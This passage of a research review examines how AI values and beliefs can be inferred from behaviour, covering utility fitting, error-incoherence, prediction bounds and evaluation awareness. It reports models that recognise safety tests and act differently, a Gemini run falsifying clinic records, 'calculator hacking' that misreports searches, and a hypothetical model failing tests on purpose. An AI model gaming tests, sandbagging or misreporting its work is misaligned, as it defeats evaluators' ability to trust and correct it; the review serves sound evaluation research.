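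Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the work without knowing which version had produced it.

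The judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with 50% expected by chance. The models could do better work. When they were directly asked to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the ordinary prompt. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

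This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as general-purpose goals, but weaker evidence that the models have no such preferences. A conscientious translator may care a lot about which charity receives the prize money and still translate every text equally well. A model may also treat the competition as fictional, although the effect of the harmful outcomes makes this less likely to be the full explanation. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could let the model choose which job to do, or make the outcome depend directly on what it does.

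### Errors that vary between runs

Another line of research starts from models' mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

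error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

The sums run over all the questions in a test. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

In the coding assistant example, suppose a summary scores 1 if it reports the bug and 0 if it doesn't, and 1 is the correct score. With 73 reports in 100 runs, the average squared error is 0.27. The average score is 0.73, so the squared bias is 0.27², or about 0.07, and the variance is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Error-incoherence is 0.20/0.27, or about 0.73. With this scoring it always equals the reporting rate, so it is 0.99 for an assistant that reports the bug 99% of the time and 0.01 for one that stays silent 99% of the time.

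Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, the longer half was more incoherent even though both halves were about equally accurate. Telling a model to use a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, and averaging several answers reduced it more.

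The effect of scale was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

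The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size. It also points out that the score is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be rated almost perfectly incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake. In a reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

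Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show how far the score can depart from the ordinary meaning of the word. They ran Hägele and colleagues' code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The table adds to their results the share of answers in each set that differ from the most common one.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Answers that differ from the most common one | Error-incoherence |
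|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 11% | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 56% | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.940 |

The first two models are equally consistent, but one is usually right and the other usually wrong. When a model's most common answer is correct, the multiple-choice version of the score counts nearly all the remaining error as variance. As models improve, they give the same wrong answer to fewer questions, so the score can rise even if their answers vary less. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, inconsistency fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families they examined.

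This is a serious problem for the claim about scale, but less of a problem for the finding about reasoning length. Models are less accurate on questions that need longer reasoning, which by itself should tend to lower the score, yet the score rises. The comparison within each question is also between answers of similar accuracy.

Graham and colleagues then tested 16 models, including newer ones like GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each of 175 questions 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. They chose short, clear questions with high stakes or fairly obvious answers, so that ambiguity and indifference wouldn't explain the disagreements. The models held an average of about 1.06 positions per question. Some models with additional training on narrow data were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure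 code held about 2.4 positions per question, though it had also become worse at mathematics.

The newer models are therefore consistent on the kind of clear questions their developers probably trained them to answer well. That is weaker evidence about cases like the coding assistant's, where two aims conflict and the instruction doesn't rank them.

### Why erratic mistakes do not rule out a goal

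Even a perfect measure of inconsistent errors wouldn't show whether a system has goals. Hägele and colleagues say that bias has a meaning only relative to a target, and in their experiments the target is the correct answer. If a model has learned a false date and gives it every time, its error is pure bias, but it isn't pursuing a goal. A model that does have its own goals might make few errors on the test, or inconsistent ones, because those goals have little to do with the questions.

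A constant goal can also produce varied actions. Suppose a model wants to fail a test and picks at random among the three wrong answers to each question. If we represent each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, its squared error is always 2. Its squared bias is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so a third of its error counts as incoherent, even though the model has followed a single plan throughout. If it wanted to avoid suspicion, it could answer most questions correctly and fail a few at random, which would make the incoherent share of its error even larger.

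For the same reason, the coding assistant's 73 reports and 27 silences don't show that it lacks values. It might be weighing two stable values that nearly balance. To find out whether variation serves a goal, an observer has to look at what the different actions achieve. For example, a thief who takes a different route every night but always ends up at the same bank is consistent about the destination, which is the better evidence of what he wants.

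*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that results can't support conclusions about models if a plausible explanation unrelated to those models would also fit the results. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the score combines failures with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues themselves describe the search for hidden goals as important further work. They also expect bias to dominate when developers train increasingly capable models towards a badly specified goal. Their data on reasoning length can still help someone decide whether to run a difficult task several times, but provide little evidence of what the model wants.

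### Two views of what a value is

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to have values. *Interpretationists*, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains and predicts its behaviour well. *Realists* such as Jerry Fodor hold that a desire is an internal state that helps to cause behaviour. On the realist view, attributing a desire to a system can predict its behaviour very well even if the system doesn't have that desire.

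Interpretationists hold that two sets of values describe the same thing if they fit a system's behaviour equally well in every situation, real or hypothetical, much as 0 °C and 32 °F are the same temperature. But the fit must be equal everywhere. An assistant that values honesty would behave differently from one that values looking successful if an honest report would make it look careless, so an observer who can't tell them apart after 100 runs needs more evidence.

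Whether two agents have different values can depend on which hypothetical situations we count. Suppose one agent values sunshine and the other values rain, but neither can affect the weather. If we include situations in which they could control it, their values differ. If we include only situations that could actually arise, an interpretationist may have to say that their values don't differ.

Interpretationists also have an answer to the reversed planner, on which every success is a failed attempt to do the opposite. On most versions of their view, interpreting a system means looking for sensible aims that it pursues fairly competently. The normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't come from observation then become part of what it means to have values. But nobody has stated precisely what counts as sensible or competent, and people with different standards may reach different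 but equally good interpretations.

For an interpretationist, having values is also a matter of degree. If a utility function predicts a model's answers to forced choices but not how hard the model works, the model has at most a narrow sort of preference. Ajayi and colleagues mention philosophers' common complaint that representing choices with a utility function "comes cheap". An interpretationist can agree and ask for a description that also predicts behaviour in new cases.

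A realist thinks there may be a fact about a system's values that its behaviour never reveals, and so has reason to look inside the system. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices, which shows that the model contains information about the ranking. However, a model that predicts human writing has to represent how much people like kayaks and dislike asteroid impacts, whether or not it favours anything itself. A realist would want to know whether altering that internal state changes what the model does, including in tasks that don't ask for a preference.

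For a realist, an inconsistent system may have a stable value whose effects other processes often override, or it may have no such state. The behaviour could be the same in both cases. An interpretationist would ask how much of the behaviour the value explains, and could reasonably stop once the best available description predicted it well enough.

### Whose values they are

Language models pose a further complication because they can play many characters. Some philosophers and AI researchers think of a model as something like a collection of possible characters, one of which takes shape during a conversation. On this view, an observer may infer the character's values and learn little about the model.

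In an experiment in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician and then fitted utilities to its choices. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The same network produced all of these rankings, so an orderly ranking isn't enough to show that the values belong to the model as a whole, just as a coherent portrayal of Macbeth's ambitions doesn't show that the actor shares them.

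The comparison with an actor has limits, because an actor has a life outside the theatre. A model that plays the same helpful assistant in nearly all its conversations may have no other set of preferences behind the role. Ajayi and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's character corresponds to stable internal representations and isn't merely a performance. A realist can ask which of these representations persist when the character changes. An interpretationist can attribute values to the character for as long as it lasts, and describe the model as tending to adopt particular characters in particular situations.

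Sometimes a model doesn't even have a consistent character. Graham and colleagues studied a model trained on harmless-looking personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked "Who are you?", the model often answers as Hitler, but it is equally likely to name Hitler when a user asks "Who am I?" An observer who asked only the first question could easily conclude that the model had adopted Hitler's identity, when it may simply bring up Hitler in many contexts.

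Anyone who infers values from behaviour therefore has to decide what they are trying to predict. If the coding assistant's honesty belongs to the character its developer trained it to play, the 100 runs may be very good evidence of how that character will behave. But a long session, an unusual instruction or a different job could bring out another character, and predicting when that will happen requires evidence from those situations.

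## How unknown beliefs limit predictions in new situations

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its values. Ben, for example, may have picked up the anchovies only because he thought they were tuna. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) counts this dependence among the two most common arguments against the view that preferences are just patterns of choice. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, one of the papers behind that argument, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

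The proofs that different reward functions can produce identical behaviour assumed that the agent understood its environment as well as the observer did. Without that assumption, a difference in what the agent wants can cancel out a difference in what it believes. Suppose the coding assistant is noisily rational with β = 1, and reporting the bug matters to it only if the programmer would otherwise miss it. It might value an informed programmer at 2 and think there is a 50% chance that the programmer would miss the bug, or it might value an informed programmer at 10 and think the chance is 10%. In both cases, the expected value of reporting is 1 higher than that of staying silent, so the assistant reports 73% of the time. But if the prompt convinces it that nobody else will check the code, it should report about 88% of the time if it values an informed programmer at 2, and almost always if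 it values one at 10.

### Interpreting a stranger

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. One of Lewis's rules for doing this, the Rationalization Principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. On its own, this rule would let an interpreter explain Karl's behaviour with strange desires and matching strange beliefs. Another rule, the Principle of Charity, excludes many of these combinations by requiring that Karl believe and want roughly what we would if we had his life history.

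The philosopher Donald Davidson faced a similar problem with language. In a well-known example, a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, whether the speaker accepts this sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, so the interpreter has too many unknowns. Davidson's interpreter deals with this by assuming that the speaker believes what she would believe in his position. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains the approach by analogy with decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires combine in choices.

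Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that decision theory can't provide what Lewis and Davidson needed, a way to work out an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences. In the version both relied on, preferences determine only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility. A product of 0.6 could mean a 30% chance of something worth 2 or a 20% chance of something worth 3. An interpreter who knew every choice an agent was disposed to make might still be unable to tell whether the agent thought snow more likely in London or in Copenhagen. Other versions separate belief from desire but require too much of the agent. One requires her to have preferences about acts that have the same outcome in every possible state of the world, even a state in which a meteorite has killed everyone.

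Lewis would have replied that some rule of interpretation must be missing. He wrote that if anyone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl fitted all the rules perfectly, this would only show that we hadn't found all the rules yet. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to hope that a better decision theory will supply the missing rules.

People who evaluate AI systems have an easier job than Lewis's interpreter, since they can ask the system questions and design situations for it. But unlike people who observe animals, they often can't start from a known goal. When a dog eyes unattended food, we can safely assume it wants the food, so we can infer something about its beliefs from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an AI system's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain.

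### A medical AI with a known goal

The main results of *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and can measure how well each decision achieves it, but doesn't know the agent's model of the world. They also assume that the agent always makes the decision it believes is best.

Bellot and colleagues represent this model as a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from some of the others and from hidden factors that vary by chance. To predict what happens if someone fixes a variable, you replace its rule with the fixed value and leave the other rules unchanged. They claim only that such a model can describe what an AI system does, not that the system literally contains one.

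An agent is *grounded* in an environment if it is right about what each of its decisions would lead to there. It is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two possible decisions, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B, and its goal is for the treatment to work. Forty per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, A works for half and B works for everyone. Among the other patients, each treatment works for a third. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B.

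A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The AI won't necessarily keep prescribing B, even though B did better in patients with good blood pressure. Those earlier patients may differ from the others in hidden ways, such as fitness or attitudes to health, that also affect how well the treatments work. The table shows two models that the AI might have. Each divides patients into five equally common types, which the observer can't see.

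| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with it, Model 1 | What works with it, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Poor | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B only | A only |
| **A works for** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **B works for** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

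Both models fit every observation. They differ only in what they predict when the drug corrects a patient's poor blood pressure, and the record contains no such patients. Although their goals are the same, an AI guided by Model 1 will prescribe B and one guided by Model 2 will prescribe A.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how far apart the AI's expectations for the two treatments could be. With the drug, B works for at least the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good. Its effect on the other 60% is unknown, so B's success rate could be anything from 40% to 100%. By the same reasoning, A's success rate lies between 20% and 80%. If B does as badly as possible and A as well as possible, B's rate minus A's is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is what Model 2 implies. In the opposite case, A's rate minus B's is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other has the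 higher success rate even in its own worst case. Both differences are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The record narrows the possible differences a little, because without it either one could be as low as −1. B could be anywhere from 0.4 worse than A to 0.8 better, so more of the range favours B. But the bounds treat all models that fit the data equally, so to estimate the probability that the AI will prescribe B, the observer also needs a view about which models of the world an AI is likely to have learned.

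### When the observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this comparison to cases where someone fixes one or more variables. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would be better even if the alternative's unknown cases went as badly as possible and the decision's went as well as possible.

In the medical example, where neither treatment affects blood pressure, this reduces to a short formula. Let s be the share of patients in the record who already had good blood pressure, and let y_A and y_B be the success rates of the two treatments among them. The observer can rule out A if

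s × (y_B − y_A) > 1 − s

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. For the test to rule anything out at these success rates, more than two-thirds of patients would need to have had good blood pressure already. Since the difference between two success rates can't exceed 1, the test can never rule anything out here unless s is above one half, which means the "new" condition must already have been present in most of the record.

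Observing the AI in more varied situations can tighten the bounds on predictions. For example, if the new situation fixes both blood pressure and weight, the bounds are tighter when the observer has already seen the AI work where something fixed blood pressure alone, provided the AI is grounded there too. Vague information about a change makes prediction harder. If the AI learns that whatever determines blood pressure has changed, but not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision.

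### What the AI believes about fairness and harm

The same method can test what an AI system believes about the fairness of its own decisions. One popular definition counts a decision as fair to a person if it would have turned out the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose a lending program's decisions about women turn out well 70% of the time. The program might believe that if these applicants had been men, the same decisions would have turned out well 0% of the time, or 100%, or anything in between. Subtracting the women's rate from this believed rate gives a difference between −0.7 and 0.3.

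Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always has a width of 1 and always includes 0. An observer who has only the behaviour can therefore never show that the AI believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is close to fair. (The result concerns the AI's beliefs. An auditor can still count how often the program lends to women and to men.)

Behaviour reveals more about harm. On the paper's definition, B harms a patient if B fails and A would have worked. Since A works for 40% of patients and B fails for 40%, the AI must believe that B harms between 0% and 40% of them. Both models in the table put the figure at 20%. (The general formula printed in the paper gives the same range here, but it can't be right in every case. If both treatments always worked, it would imply that B harms everyone.)

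### Weaker assumptions

Real AI systems won't understand their environments perfectly, and they may pursue something slightly different from the goal the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example under several other assumptions.

| Assumption | Worst case for B compared with A | Worst case for A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is exactly right about the observed environment | −0.40 | −0.80 |
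| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is met at least 90% of the time when the treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues something with no known link to the treatment working | −1 | −1 |

The third row combines uncertainty about beliefs with uncertainty about goals. Even if the proxy were met every time the treatment worked, B's worst case would be −0.60 instead of −0.40, because the proxy might also be met when the treatment failed. For example, an AI that wants patients to *report* feeling better might favour a treatment that makes them cheerful without curing them.

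An agent may also ignore small differences between options. The observer can then rule out a decision only if an alternative is better by more than the smallest difference the agent responds to.

The results also assume unlimited data, a world without feedback loops, and a record in which the AI has tried every decision in every kind of circumstance. If the AI had always prescribed B, the observer would know even less about how it would compare B with A.

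### A known goal and an unknown next move

The medical example shows that a correct account of an agent's goal may not predict what it does in other settings. If the AI began prescribing A to patients on the second drug, Model 2 would explain the switch without any change in the goal, so the switch would not show that the AI had never cared about patients' health. Surprising behaviour in a new setting is therefore weak evidence about values unless the observer has some idea of what the agent believes about that setting.

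An observer can easily overlook this problem, because good predictions in familiar settings may not require knowing an agent's beliefs. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a neural network predicted which of 24 locations an agent was heading for. It estimated the agent's desires and its beliefs about which locations were closed. Removing the part that handled beliefs barely affected the predictions, because the agents never believed more than five locations were closed. But the reduced network could no longer predict what an agent would do if it believed a particular location was closed.

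### Ruling out only the dangerous decision

Bellot and colleagues point out that bounds can still provide a safety guarantee. A hospital may not need to know which treatment the AI will choose, as long as it won't choose a dangerous one. This requires much less than predicting the AI's choice. If 80% of patients in the record had good blood pressure, with the same success rates as before, B would work for at least 80% of patients on the drug and A for at most 60%, so the observer could rule out A.

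With the original record, though, the guarantee is hard to get. Suppose treatment C has failed every patient who took it. Combined with the drug, C might still work for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug corrects, which is more than B's worst case of 40%. The theorem therefore can't rule out that the AI will prescribe C.

Most doctors would rule it out anyway, because they don't expect a blood pressure drug to make a useless treatment effective. Causal assumptions like this can tighten the bounds a lot. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the success of treatment, results for patients with naturally good blood pressure would reliably predict results for everyone on the drug. B would then work for 100% and A for 50%. But the AI's choice depends on its own beliefs about causes, so a true assumption helps the observer only if the AI shares it.

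### Asking and experimenting

An observer can also try to find out what the AI believes, most simply by describing a patient on the second drug and asking what the AI would prescribe. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis and warn that a system may not do what it says it would.

People may also misreport their beliefs. Someone who has acted selfishly, for example, may claim to have expected selfishness from others. Andreoni and Sanchez (2014), in *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?*, therefore had people play a game of trust, say what they had expected their opponents to do, and complete a separate task designed to reveal their true beliefs. An evaluator could similarly compare an AI's answers with its choices in a task where acting on a false belief would leave it worse off, though a system that recognises the test might change both its answers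 and its choices.

Experiments can in principle reveal much about an agent's beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals, some requiring many steps, must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof also gives a method for extracting that model from the agent's policy. Roughly, the observer sets the agent many goals and works out from its choices what the agent expects each action to do. The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, although random behaviour makes the extracted model less accurate.

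This addresses the problem better than watching the agent pursue one goal in one place. But the method needs the agent's goals as well as its policy, just as inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of the world to infer the goals. It works if the agent pursues the goals the observer sets. If the medical AI also cared about keeping costs down, its preference for cheap treatments could look like a belief that cheap treatments work better.

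## What a finite set of tests can show

Evaluators can count how often a system misbehaves even if they can't work out what it values or believes. The count is easiest to interpret when the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will later use the system.

### When tests are a random sample of later use

Suppose an evaluator gives a new version of the coding assistant 1,000 tasks, drawn at random from those it will face later, and never catches it hiding a bug. If the assistant hides a bug on a share p of tasks, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

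(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. An assistant with a higher rate would slip up at least once in more than 95% of such test rounds, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.3%. After n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n.

At a rate of 0.3%, a million uses would still produce about 3,000 violations. The evaluator would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million. The limit is also an average, so an assistant could stay within it while hiding every bug from one client in 400 and being honest with everyone else. The limit holds only if the evaluator notices every violation. If the grading catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

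The bound applies to how often the assistant fails to report bugs, whatever its values. An assistant that only wants to look successful will also pass if reporting bugs makes it look good on these tasks. This needn't worry a developer who only wants to know how many bugs will go unreported. But the bound holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same. Once the mix changes, the developer needs to know the assistant's values to predict what it will do.

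OpenAI has come fairly close to this favourable case. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For three models in the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

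The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say that the rest would have been within a factor of about 2.5. The 3/n rule accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors caused by such differences. Random samples can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would be absent from a random sample of one million about 90% of the time.

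### Passing every test and failing elsewhere

Most safety tests are nothing like a random sample of later use, because evaluators deliberately write scenarios that might provoke a failure. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that passing such tests can't show which of several possible systems the evaluator is dealing with. He relies on these premises:

- Tests are finite. The evaluator sees what the system does in some interactions and never in all of them.
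- The space of possible systems is rich. It contains systems that agree on every test and differ elsewhere.
- Behaviour may depend on cues correlated with testing, such as the format of a prompt or the wording of the instructions. The system doesn't have to recognise the test as a test, as long as its behaviour varies with something that tends to be present in tests.

Take two systems, θ and θ′, that agree on every test. For any set of test results D,

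P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′)

One system may follow the rules everywhere and another only where evaluators look. The test results are equally probable under both systems, so evaluators cannot tell them apart, however they score the results. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. Compliance therefore identifies only the class of systems that would have passed, which includes both.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always had guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in later use. One agent avoided the lava either way. Another took the safe path when it saw plenty of guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut to save steps. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In later use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. He also describes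 an agent that needs the guardrails to find its way. Without them it would fail through incompetence rather than to save steps, and the tests couldn't pick it out either.

The proof needs only the first two premises, because if two systems agree on every test, it doesn't matter why they differ elsewhere. The cues explain how a system could pass so many tests and still be dangerous. A system that misbehaves 1% of the time, in both tests and real use, has about a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a set. But a system that responds to a cue that perfectly distinguishes tests from real use could pass all of them and still misbehave in every real use.

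This is a weaker obstacle than potential shaping, which changes an agent's reward function without changing its behaviour anywhere in its environment. The systems in Santos-Grueiro's argument behave differently in at least one situation, so a test of that situation would tell them apart.

### Is this only the problem of induction?

Any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses about what nobody has observed yet. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that philosophers of science have long known this. If his argument stopped at the first two premises, it would also apply to aircraft, since no number of safe flights logically rules out a failure on the next one. People still fly because they have good reason to think the next flight will be like the earlier ones.

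Test results are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere if a system responds to cues that it is being tested. An aircraft flies the same way with an inspector on board, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only then. Thousands more laboratory tests would have given the same low readings. Santos-Grueiro argues that more data of the same kind doesn't help with AI systems either, because the choice of test affects the behaviour under test.

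The argument leaves open whether such differences can be detected, and in the Volkswagen case researchers did detect one by measuring emissions on the road. The objection is right that the logic is that of ordinary induction, but the doubt is more specific than usual. An evaluator can investigate it by asking which cues reveal a test and whether the system responds to them.

### How likely the rival systems are

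Several systems can fit the same test results without being equally likely. Suppose that before testing, an evaluator gives a 90% probability to an assistant that always reports bugs, 9% to one that hides 1% of them everywhere, and 1% to one that hides them only outside tests. A thousand clean tests practically rule out the second assistant, but the third rises from 1% to about 1.1%. It would remain one-ninetieth as likely as the honest assistant after any number of further clean tests, because both would pass every test. An evaluator who thinks that ratio should be lower needs a reason other than the test results, most obviously one based on how developers train these systems.

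One such reason is that training may favour simple solutions, and "report bugs" is simpler than "report bugs if this looks like a test". Santos-Grueiro replies that he has built a small language model whose behaviour depends on such a cue. This shows that training can produce such systems, but because he set out to make one, it is poor evidence of how often they arise unintentionally.

Training scores don't establish what a model values, since violations that happen only outside training don't affect the scores. A model that can work out what its graders want also has an advantage throughout training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites research in which reasoning about oversight emerged in OpenAI's o3 model purely from training meant to improve its capabilities.

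However, the dangerous rival explanation holds only if the system can spot a test and also has some tendency to misbehave when it doesn't see one. Demonstrating the ability is easy in current models, but the tendency to misbehave has to be shown case by case.

### How well current models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* here means behaviour that depends on cues that the system is being tested. Many papers instead use the term for the ability to tell tests from real use, which a model can have without behaving differently.

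Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and asked whether each was a test. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

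Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, because a model may notice less when it isn't asked. The scores also depend on which model's transcripts are used. All the models judged real conversations with Claude to be more lifelike than those with other models, and this effect was large enough to change the rankings.

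A model can identify tests far more often when asked than it mentions them unprompted. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2, when asked, classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, mostly by noticing obvious features such as exam-style questions. Without prompting, its chain of thought showed awareness of an alignment test in 27% of transcripts from a set of tests for scheming, 1.2% from tests for cheating, and 0.018% of real conversations.

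*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post fairly criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

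A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured which way a model's behaviour shifts when it is told it is being tested. When a sentence was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. The sentence may also have hinted that the method mattered as well as the result, in which case a user who gave the same hint in real work might see the same improvement.

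### When recognising a test makes behaviour worse

If awareness of being tested only ever improved a system's behaviour, the system would misbehave at least as often in real use as it did in tests.

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes the reverse effect in Gemini models. In one scenario, a clinic's patient records are incomplete just before an audit, and the model can either falsify the missing data or let the clinic fail. Across this and two other groups of scenarios, Gemini's rate of unethical behaviour was only slightly lower when its reasoning clearly treated the situation as artificial than it was overall. This average combined two opposite effects. Gemini behaved better when its reasoning treated the situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it treated the situation as a puzzle or a part to play in a simulation, apparently because the bad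 action looked like the intended solution. In one run, Gemini manipulated the data even though its reasoning had identified an ethics test, which it described with delight as "an incredibly clever puzzle".

Google DeepMind notes that these are only correlations. An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), comes closer to showing a cause. It compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

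Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings, success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower than in real use. Agents that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack and deliberately ignored it. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

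These results may also explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The sentence mentioned a test and also indicated that the test was about behaviour.

A failed test is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a passed one. The medical AI's choice of treatment depended on its beliefs about a drug, and a model's choice to falsify records may depend on whether it believes the patients exist. A model that cheats in what it thinks is a game might never cheat in a real clinic. But Google DeepMind rightly doesn't treat this as an excuse, because a model that readily assumes a task is a puzzle may assume the same about real work.

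### Whether more realistic tests help

Santos-Grueiro proves that a system can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that it can tell them apart. If the two are equally common,

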